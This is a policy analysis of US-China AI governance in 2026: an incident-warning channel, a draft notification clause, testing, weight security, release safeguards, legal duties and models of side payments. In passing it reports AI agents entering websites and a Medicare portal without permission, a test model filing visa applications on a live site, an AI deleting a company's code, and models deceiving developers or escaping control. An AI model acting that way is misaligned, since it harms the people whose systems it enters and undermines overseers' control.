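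So the evidence for the understanding comes mainly from one American official's interview. Bessent may well be right about what the leaders said, since he travelled to Asia with Trump. But without an agreed text, either side could later deny that a particular weapon broke the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the principle and told VOA that the states need to define which decisions humans must make. He fears that otherwise commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

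Reports of a wider deal are weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on basic safety rules, but the Chinese account doesn't mention any, and it is unclear what they would be. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the same gathering in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He could hold both views if he wants each country to make its own rules, though he has not said what those rules should be.

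### The round due in November

The leaders' conversation arguably met the promise to exchange views in November, but it left officials to settle how the channel would work. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, and that their teams had been discussing its agenda and participants in person and online. It is not yet clear whether the round took place or what it produced.

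The preparations survived two shocks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia resigned after revelations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. In 2024 a quarrel over export controls had dominated the Geneva talks. This time China objected to the new rules, but the leaders still discussed AI three days later.

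This might mean that Beijing now values the dialogue for its own sake, or that it wanted to keep Trump friendly. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg, in the article NDTV carried, that Trump is Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls. If she is right, the AI talks could suffer once Trump leaves office, or if the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, breaks down.

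### What other governments have agreed

The channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out other states that suffer the same harms. German programmers and the Australian government were among the first outside the United States to be affected by runaway American AI agents, and the channel would not have warned either of them.

The agreements with the widest support were made at the United Nations, but they are also the weakest. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use it. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, but neither is binding.

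In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who will summarise research each year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules or inspect anything, but the panel could be useful for a treaty if it persuaded sceptical governments that a harm is real.

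China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea at a conference there in July 2025 and presented it partly as a way to share AI with developing countries. At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times. Access to technology appeals to states with no frontier developer, but providing it doesn't require China to restrain its own companies.

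The United States has moved away from these efforts. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but refused to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris summit, which China signed. In February 2026 it was one of two states to vote against appointing the members of the UN panel. Stan reports that after the September summit Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

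American opposition to global bodies makes a treaty with many members unlikely for now. A bilateral deal, which Washington can shape directly, is more feasible, but it would do much less against harms like biological misuse, where every state with a capable developer has to take part.

### Has it been easier to leave out the military?

If civilian AI were the easier subject, one would expect agreements on it to come first and go further. The record between the United States and China doesn't show that:

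| Date | Commitment | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Military | Statements by both governments |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Not limited to civilian AI | Statements by both governments |
| September 2026 | A memorandum on crisis communications between the armed forces, still to be signed | Military, not specific to AI | China's statement |
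| November 2026 | Exchange of testing practices | Mainly civilian | Bessent's expectation |
| November 2026 | People take part in major military operations | Military | Bessent's account |

The first concrete commitment was about nuclear weapons, and it came six months after talks on general AI risks had gone badly. The incident channel isn't clearly civilian either, since neither text excludes military systems and the Americans had asked for alerts about threats to national security. The two governments haven't tried to draw the line between civilian and military AI that a treaty on shared harms would need.

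The Chinese and US armed forces also have more practice at this kind of cooperation. Their officers met in Shanghai in November to review rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A working group on crisis communications had held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These talks aren't about AI, but they have agreed rules and regular reviews, which the AI channel still lacks. Both states fear an accidental war, so their armed forces have a shared harm to prevent despite their rivalry.

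Agreement on military AI has been no easier to reach at larger meetings. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a plan for its responsible use, but China did not. In February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed a similar declaration in Spain.

This doesn't disprove the case for leaving the military out, which is about agreements that limit what states can do. The two governments have made no such agreements in either field. It is easy to pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, or to talk about risks, because neither pledge requires a state to give anything up. The record suggests that how much states had to give up has mattered more than whether the subject was military, but it can't show whether military or non-military limits would be easier to negotiate.

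### Alarm, summits and the American lead

A new alarm shared by both governments better explains the timing of the incident channel. Trump's officials showed little interest in AI talks until Mythos appeared, then revived them within weeks. In the summer before the September agreement, American AI agents broke into websites at home and abroad, and the agreement dealt with that kind of event. The Ministry of State Security's warning about such agents suggests that Chinese officials had also become more worried.

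Chernobyl had a similar effect in 1986, but the notification convention that followed covered only warnings. Alarm about AI has so far had equally limited results. It persuaded Trump to accept a hotline, but he continued to reject any slowdown.

Besides alarm, summit diplomacy could explain these commitments. All the commitments in the table came at or around a meeting of the two presidents, except Bessent's hopes for testing, which he announced nine days before one. Leaders like to have something to announce, and a dialogue on AI is easier to announce than a deal on chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says that both sides may prefer to begin with easy subjects. He meant farm trade and counted AI among the hard subjects, but the same reasoning would favour a vague AI promise over a precise one.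 The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

American confidence may have helped too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, told AFP that Trump's belief in the US lead gives him more freedom to approve AI discussions. Bessent's remark in May supports this view. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that limits are easiest to agree on before one country pulls far ahead. Perhaps a comfortable lead makes a government more willing to talk but less willing to make concessions. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

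These causes are hard to separate because Mythos both frightened American officials and made them feel further ahead. Alarm also does little to explain the military pledges, since no known accident with a military AI system preceded either one. The Biden administration was seeking the nuclear pledge before Mythos existed, and got it from a Chinese government that still regarded runaway AI as almost theoretical.

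## What would an agreement need to contain?

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 would let either government warn the other of an AI incident, but neither has to use it. A duty to warn would be the smallest useful step beyond that. States could then add more demanding duties and stop when the burden becomes too great for them.

| Duty | Main harm it addresses | Cost to the leading state | Cost to the lagging state |
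|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of incidents | Agents that exceed their instructions | Embarrassment, probably more often at first | Embarrassment, and a new reporting system |
| Use the same testing methods | Misuse and loss of control, by showing how near they are | Know-how that could help a rival | More tests to pay for |
| Guard model weights | Theft by criminals | Money | Money |
| Require safeguards before release | Biological and cyber misuse | Some delay, and a new law | Some delay, and less open release |
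| Limit the most dangerous systems | Loss of control | Part of its lead | Part of its chance to catch up |

### What should trigger a warning?

In October 2026 VOA asked American specialists what the two governments might report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, suggested a warning whenever an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on incidents that do physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

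Triolo's trigger is easy to apply because a developer only has to know where its agent went, but it could produce a large number of warnings about trivial intrusions. Chan's would produce fewer, but the developer may never see the harm because it happens in the other country.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in existing laws. They drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. A developer can often see that someone has stolen its model's weights, or that the model has helped a user with a weapon, but it can't see what happens next. A rule that waits for confirmed harm will therefore miss some of the most dangerous incidents.

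Gomez and colleagues take their remedy from public health. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a state must report even a single case of smallpox. They would apply the same rule to three kinds of AI incident: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. They think this is justified only when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. They chose the cases on which they tested their criteria, so the results are better evidence of gaps in current laws than of how well the criteria would work.

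Near misses are harder to classify. One of the ten cases was a flaw that exposed the database of a platform for AI agents. It did little damage but could have done a great deal, and under the criteria it qualified for an alert rather than a full international response. An agreement could leave such cases to regular meetings and reserve urgent warnings for incidents that are still unfolding or have already crossed a border.

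Many AI accidents do not require a warning to foreign governments, even when they are disastrous for the company involved. For example, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

### A draft notification clause

These terms combine the proposals. The time limits are only suggestions.

| Element | Possible terms |
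|---|---|
| Trigger | A state learns that an AI system operated from its territory has entered a computer system in the other state without permission, has caused serious harm there, or has escaped its operator's control and could reach the other state. Criminals' theft of a frontier model's weights also counts. |
| Deadline | A company tells its own government within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The government warns the other state within another 24 hours, or within one hour if the incident affects nuclear command, hospitals or power grids. |
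| Content | When and where it happened, which systems it affected, whether it is still going on, what the developer has done, and whom to contact. |
| Recipient | A technical office with staff on duty at all hours, which alerts the country's leader in the gravest cases. |
| Secrets | The sender may leave out weights, code and methods of attack, except for what the victim needs to close the hole. The recipient may use the report only to limit the damage. |
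| Follow-up | The developer keeps its logs. The sender gives an update within three days and a full account within 30, and experts from both states then review the case. |

A state planning an attack would not report it, so the clause can cover only accidents and crimes by private groups. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh accept this limit in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a provisional proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They would use other channels for incidents that clearly come from a hostile state, and keep questions of blame out of the proposed channel.

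They would also make every warning voluntary, because a channel without enforceable commitments is easier to agree on. That is a reasonable start, but a government has the most reason to keep quiet when one of its own companies has done something embarrassing. The superpowers kept quiet when their underground nuclear tests leaked. The Early Notification Convention offers a compromise by requiring warnings for a list of accidents and leaving the rest voluntary.

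Existing hotlines would be inadequate. According to Elmgren and Koh, a call on the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after two military planes collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the AI channel and use it routinely, so that it works in an emergency. They suggest the State Department and CAISI on the American side, and the Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator on the Chinese side.

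Technical staff matter as much as the line itself. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a deal between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend modeling the dialogue on the regular talks on military encounters at sea, which have kept to a narrow subject. Besides notifying each other of incidents, the two sides would agree on definitions, share routine information and review incidents afterwards. The reviews might do the most to prevent further accidents, because a notification only tells the other side that something has already gone wrong.

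The clause would embarrass the United States more than China at first, since American agents caused the known incidents abroad. In return, Washington could explain an intrusion before Beijing took it for an attack. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government would probably send fewer warnings if they appeared in the other side's press.

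### Do governments have to be told at home?

Triolo thinks both countries first need rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents to their governments, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. He thinks the two countries then need a shared threshold for when to tell each other.

The United States had no general federal law of this kind as of late November 2026. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force responded by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies published incident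 practices the next day, but these are voluntary.

The word "must" is strong, but it appears in a task force's announcement, not in a statute with penalties. The choice of Michael also fits poorly with the advice to keep the channel civilian. Chinese officials may hesitate to describe their companies' accidents to an office that shares its reports with the American military.

The AI Kill Switch Act, one of several bills before Congress, would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill leaves out incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might therefore not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which preceded the bill by days and began in a test of an unreleased model.

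California's SB 53, a binding law in force since January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. According to Gomez and colleagues, most of its triggers require harm to have happened. Stolen model weights count only after death, injury or property damage, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The one trigger that needs no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

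China has more reporting duties, but they fit this purpose poorly too. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content and illegal uses they discover. Since November 2025, companies that run networks in China have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. These rules mainly concern content and networks inside the country. It is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to tell anyone if its agent gained unintended access to a foreign hospital's records.

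China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but Elmgren and Koh consider domestic reporting underdeveloped in both countries. They would set up the channel anyway, because mature reporting systems could take too long to develop.

Companies' public reports can't fill the gap. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks. Chinese companies may tell their government more than they tell the public, but a foreign government would have no way of knowing.

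### The clause applied to the Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, and the company learned of it in August. Suppose the United States and Australia had already agreed to the clause.

The incident would meet the first trigger, because the agents had no permission to open the files. It would fail Chan's test unless someone showed serious harm. It would also fall outside Elmgren and Koh's proposed definition, which requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Australia would surely have wanted to know, so the lower threshold works better here.

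If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on, say, 10 August, it would have told the American government by 11 August, and Australia would have heard by 12 August. The first message could have included the portal's name, the dates, and whether the agents still had access. Australian technicians would have needed to know how the agents got in, but the public wouldn't. Australia could then have asked which files the agents opened and whether copies remained on OpenAI's machines, and requested logs to support the answers.

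But the clause would not have shortened the two months it took OpenAI to notice. To do that, the agreement would also have to make developers record which outside systems their agents contact and check those records soon after each test. A weekly check might have brought the warning forward to June.

The same incident on a Chinese government portal would have been much harder to settle, because the logs that could prove it was an accident might also reveal how OpenAI tests its models. The clause lets the sender withhold such details, but a report with large gaps would be less convincing. The two states could agree in advance on the minimum records a developer must be ready to hand over.

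### Shared testing methods

Two states that test the same model differently can disagree about whether it is dangerous. A common testing method would specify which abilities to test, at what stage, how hard testers should try to get around the safeguards, and how to report the results. The later duties depend on this method because they apply only to models above some level of danger, though the method itself prevents no harm directly.

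The leading state would have more to lose from sharing its testing methods. Good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model, and the same techniques can improve a product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A precise test of hacking ability also gives a rival's developers a score to aim for.

States could therefore share procedures and general-purpose testing software but keep their most sensitive test questions secret. Each would test its own models for weapons-related abilities and report only whether a model passed an agreed level. The other side would have to trust that report or find a way to check it. Treasury Secretary Bessent's hope of exchanging best practices fits the easier part of this arrangement, which is sharing procedures and software.

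### Security of model weights

A duty to guard model weights against theft by criminals and terrorists would require each developer to limit who can access the weights, watch for unusual copying and keep them on machines that are hard to break into. These measures cost money and irritate engineers, but they shouldn't delay a new model by much.

An agreement to secure model weights wouldn't require the two states to describe their defences to each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* compares the task with setting international encryption standards, which let countries agree on security requirements while keeping their own implementations secret. A standard for weights could work similarly if it were general enough not to reveal weaknesses.

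Better security also keeps out spies, which would make it harder for China to copy American models. But American companies can improve their security whether or not China signs, so by signing China would give up little that it could count on keeping. The duty would apply only to models that developers keep closed, because published weights don't need protection from theft.

### Minimum safeguards before release

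To reduce biological and cyber misuse, states could forbid the release of a dangerous model until it has adequate safeguards. The developer would have to show that the model refuses to help cause an epidemic even when skilled testers try to trick it. For agents, the developer would have to show that it can monitor them and shut them down.

China, the lagging state, is closer to having the necessary laws and procedures. Its internet regulator already oversees security assessments before companies deploy models, though it would have to add tests for the harms the agreement covers. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill introduced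 in November would require a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days.

A sixty-day review equals a quarter to a third of an American lead of six to eight months. It would shorten the lead by less than that, because it would delay a model's release but not the training of the next one, and because Chinese developers would face a similar wait.

The duty would also burden China more because Chinese companies depend much more on releasing open-weight models than the leading American ones do. Anyone who downloads such a model can strip out its safeguards, so requiring safeguards to last would amount to banning the open release of the most dangerous models. To have any chance of acceptance, the rule would have to apply only to models above a high threshold.

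Anthropic's draft federal bill contains a threshold for harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could ask a judge to block a model only if officials could foresee a risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Anthropic would be subject to this rule itself, which gives it a reason to set the bar high. Still, a high bar suits a ban better than a reporting duty, because losing a product to a mistaken ban is much worse for a company than the awkward phone call that follows a mistaken warning.

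### Limits on the most dangerous systems

The most demanding duty would bar states from building certain systems until they knew how to control them. It is the only duty on the list that directly addresses loss of control, because a system that can escape its developer may do so before anyone releases it.

An agreement could cap the computing power used to train any one model, or ban systems that improve themselves without human approval. A cap is easier to measure, but it would need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. A limit on abilities addresses the danger more directly, but Rendall and colleagues warn that current assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong.

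Either limit brings back the problem of relative gains. The two states could put off that dispute by agreeing now to stop later if a model showed specified warning signs in the shared tests. They would give up almost nothing until the signs appeared, so this agreement would be easier to sign, but it would be harder to keep because by then one side would have a very powerful system almost ready.

### Joint safety research

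Besides carrying out these duties within their own borders, the two states could have their researchers work together on making AI safer. Rivals have cooperated on safety before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

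AI safety is rarely easy to separate from the rest of the technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, identifies four risks of joint work. It could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate damage. The paper assesses four areas of research against these risks.

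Bucknall and colleagues consider **verification** one of the two easier areas. Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. Confirming that amount doesn't teach anyone how to build a better model. The work still carries risks, since designing a device to monitor chips may require knowledge of the chips' weaknesses, and a partner could hide a flaw in the device that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

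The other easier area is **protocols**, meaning written procedures such as a common definition of an AI incident. These mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is that states and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

**Infrastructure** is harder to cooperate on, since a shared computing centre can train harmful systems as well as test safe ones. **Evaluations** are also harder, because they involve techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Some work in both areas carries much less risk, and rivals could share general testing software or study how well monitoring systems catch a misbehaving agent. The ranking rests on the researchers' judgement and doesn't compare the benefits of each area, so a harder area might still be worth pursuing.

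Some safety techniques also make models more capable, which is an obstacle to sharing them. To make chatbots less harmful, companies had people rate the chatbots' answers and trained the models to produce answers that people preferred. This also made the models more useful and easier to sell. An American official could fairly object that sharing the next technique of this kind would help Chinese companies compete.

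Stafford and colleagues found that safer technology can lead states to take greater risks. This would apply even if a safety technique did nothing for capability. In an invented example, a state can deploy a cautious system with a 2% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance, and will accept up to a 12% chance for the extra power. It chooses the cautious system. If joint research then halves the powerful system's risk to 10%, the state switches, and the danger rises from 2% to 10%. People end up safer than before only if research brings the powerful system's risk below 2%.

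If the state fears its rival so much that it would accept a 25% risk of disaster, it already uses the powerful system, so the same research cuts the danger from 20% to 10%. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, safety advances are therefore more likely to reduce the total risk when the states are more hostile to each other, because hostile states already have less caution to give up. Hostility itself never makes a disaster less likely in the model.

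Joint research is easier to justify on systems that both countries already deploy. American and Chinese companies are releasing agents anyway, so better ways to contain them would probably reduce accidents. Research that made a self-improving system look just safe enough to build could make accidents more likely, unless the agreement also limited such systems.

### The duty that already exists

International law already forbids states to let serious harm spread from their territory. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Arbitrators ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, where the evidence is clear and convincing. They held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter. The United States might similarly be responsible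 for an accident at OpenAI.

The International Court of Justice has since confirmed the no-harm rule for environmental damage. It is a duty of due diligence, so a state must take reasonable care, but harm alone doesn't mean it broke the law. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the details in draft articles. Under these, a state should assess hazardous activities before it permits them, consult the countries at risk, and notify them without delay in an emergency. The articles never became a treaty, though parts reflect binding custom.

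It is unclear how much of this covers AI. The articles apply to harm through "physical consequences", such as smoke or a flood. A pathogen made with AI help would qualify more easily than a crippled payment system, and the intrusion into the Medicare portal probably wouldn't qualify at all. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful acts by computer, but only as a voluntary norm. Because of the word "knowingly", the norm also wouldn't apply to a government whose companies had told it nothing.

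No one has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model, either. A smelter's owner can measure sulphur in the air and compare it with a limit, but AI has no agreed limit. A victim would also struggle to prove which model a criminal had used. If the criminal was in a third country and the model was Chinese, lawyers could argue for years over whether the harm came from Chinese territory.

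The law is even less certain about disasters that have never happened. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

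Their argument, which rests on the precautionary principle, would give both governments a duty to act before anyone can prove the danger. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires, and the United States has long resisted treating it as binding law. The right to life is also a weak basis for a bargain between the United States and China. China signed the main human rights treaty protecting that right in 1998 but has never ratified it, while the United States ratified the treaty but denies that it applies outside American territory.

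A new agreement could settle some of this by treating a party that carries out the listed duties as having taken reasonable care. It could also count harm to computer systems, even without physical damage. Both governments would then know their duties, and a government that had carried them out would have a defence if an accident still happened.

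## What would persuade each side to sign?

Some of the duties in the previous section would burden one state more than the other. Requiring safeguards before models are released, for example, would affect China more because its companies rely so much on open-weight models. A state that expects to lose from an agreement will refuse it unless the other side offers what economists call a side payment, which can be money, technology or access.

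Suppose the precaution costs each state 4, as in the first worked example. Each state's precaution still prevents damage of 3 in the leading state, but only 1.5 in the lagging state, where fewer hospitals and banks depend on vulnerable systems. If both act, the leading state avoids 6 in damage and gains 2. The lagging state avoids only 3 and loses 1, so it would rather have no agreement. If the leading state pays the lagging state between 1 and 2, both are better off than without an agreement.

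The timing of the payment is harder to settle than the amount. If the leading state pays everything on signing, the lagging state can keep the money and skip the precaution. If it pays in instalments, the lagging state has to trust it to keep paying for years.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the leading state pays with technology. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its details may change. Two states build up knowledge of ordinary AI, and enough of it eventually produces a breakthrough called transformative AI. Neither state knows in advance how much is enough. In each period:

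1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Research may produce a discovery, an accident, both or neither. An accident hurts both states equally, whoever caused it.
3. The state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to give to the other.

If both states have a discovery, each gets half its value, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of it. In every period after the breakthrough, the winner receives a benefit and the loser suffers a loss.

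Without a deal, the states race, although one that falls far behind may drop out. Under the deal, the lagging state stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the lagging state one older piece of knowledge, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader fails to share, or the lagging state does any research, both return to racing permanently.

The lagging state gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Accidents also become rarer, because only one state is experimenting and it has already tested everything it passes on.

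### Why the gap matters

In one numerical case, each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period. A state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and one discovery in ten brings the breakthrough. Winning adds 1 a period to a state's payoff and losing subtracts 4. Each state's research causes accidents that reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period.

- If the gap is one discovery, the lagging state refuses the deal. It would save 1.25 a period in research and accidents, but a single lucky discovery could bring it level in a race where the winner ends up 5 a period better off than the loser.
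- If the gap is two, both states accept.
- If the gap is three or more, the leader refuses, because it will probably win anyway. A leader very far ahead gains 0.45 a period by keeping one more discovery to itself, and the lagging state's accidents cost it only 0.25.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on high stakes. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the lagging state would accept however far behind it was, but the leader has less to fear from a race and never shares. High stakes help in this model because the leader shares to remove its own risk of defeat. But in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, a bigger advantage for the winner makes a pause harder.

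A large gap can also help, if ordinary discoveries are worth less. With the other numbers unchanged, the cutoffs work out as follows:

| Value of each discovery | What happens if the lagging state is very far behind |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.33 | It gives up research without a deal |
| About 0.33 to 0.5 | It would race, so the leader shares technology to prevent accidents |
| Above 0.5 | Both race |

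If a discovery is worth 0.5, the leader loses half of that value by sharing it, the same 0.25 it would lose from the lagging state's accidents. If the discovery is worth more, a leader that is far ahead prefers to put up with the accidents.

AI already earns its developers a lot of money, so the last row may be the closest to reality. But nobody knows whether an American lead of six to eight months corresponds to one discovery in the model or five.

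### Why cash may fail

Suppose the leader pays the lagging state to stop research but shares no technology. The gap widens with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually the lagging state is too far behind to race, and the leader has no more reason to pay. The lagging state expects this, so it starts racing again before it reaches that point. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning repeats until neither side has any reason to begin. A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, because the lagging state can take it and keep racing.

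Sharing technology keeps the lagging state close enough to resume the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. According to the public abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, such deals can therefore work when the leader "cannot credibly promise to simply pay the laggard not to race."

Cash works for some parameter values in the model, including some where sharing doesn't. It fails mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. The Montreal Protocol's fund avoided this problem because developing countries could have built CFC factories at any time, so the donors' reason to pay did not fade.

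The deal can work without either side seeing everything the other does. In one version of the model, the lagging state can do research in secret, but using the results openly or having an accident would expose it. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it hands over one piece of technology on a fixed schedule. Both versions allow a deal for some parameter values, although the second can collapse if the leader has the bad luck to discover nothing and runs out of technology to hand over.

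The weakest assumption is that a state can stop research for years and then resume at full strength. In practice, engineers would leave and laboratories would close, so the threat to race would weaken much as it does under cash payments. The lagging state must also accept that it will lose the race, which China is very unlikely to do.

A treaty on shared harms would require much less. Chinese developers could keep building models and would only need to take more care, so China could resume its old practices whenever the United States broke its word. Even cash payments would be easier to sustain under such a treaty.

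### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and some could have built a bomb within years.

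The superpowers began revising the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967. Article IV commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Article III says that inspections must not hamper members' economic or technological development. In return, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. About 40 countries have been capable of building the bomb, and nine have done so. American and Soviet security guarantees, as well as the treaty, deserve some of the credit for the low number.

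The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade. Stafford and Trager report his argument that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some states outside the treaty. They reply that the promise of help was still essential to winning over the states that had to give something up.

A more serious criticism is that civilian aid spread the means to build weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Several statistical studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek and acquire weapons. That doesn't prove the aid was the cause, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. One of the studies also finds that joining the treaty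 made a weapons programme less likely. After India's test, most major suppliers helped only states that had joined nonproliferation agreements, which gave others a reason to join.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes that the system failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have", according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*. His agency runs the inspections, so he would naturally defend them.

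The same criticism is stronger for AI. A nuclear power station is different from a bomb, and inspectors can monitor its fuel, but a state that receives chips or training methods to build a medical model can use them for almost any other model.

The United States and the Soviet Union were also on the same side of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, offering technology to states that were behind them both. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for a joint American and Chinese offer to other countries than for an American offer to China.

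### What could Washington offer?

Most proposals for sharing AI's gains are about fairness or development. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or social benefits. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* divides the options into resources for developing AI, access to advanced AI, and money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers something closer to a side payment, namely how the US government could offer money or monitored access to the best private models to secure international agreements.

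The offers differ in whether the United States could take them back:

| Offer | Value to China | Can the United States withdraw it? | Main American worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | High | Not once delivered | Military use |
| Rented computing power | High | Yes | Faster Chinese progress |
| Use of frontier models | Moderate | Yes | Copying through distillation |
| Safety tools and tests | Moderate | No | Some also improve capability |
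| Money | Low | Only future payments | Opposition in Congress |

Washington would prefer to offer benefits it can withdraw, so that it could punish China for breaking a promise. But Beijing would be unwise to give up much for benefits it could lose that way. Delivering chips in batches is a possible compromise, since China would keep the chips it had received and the United States could withhold the rest.

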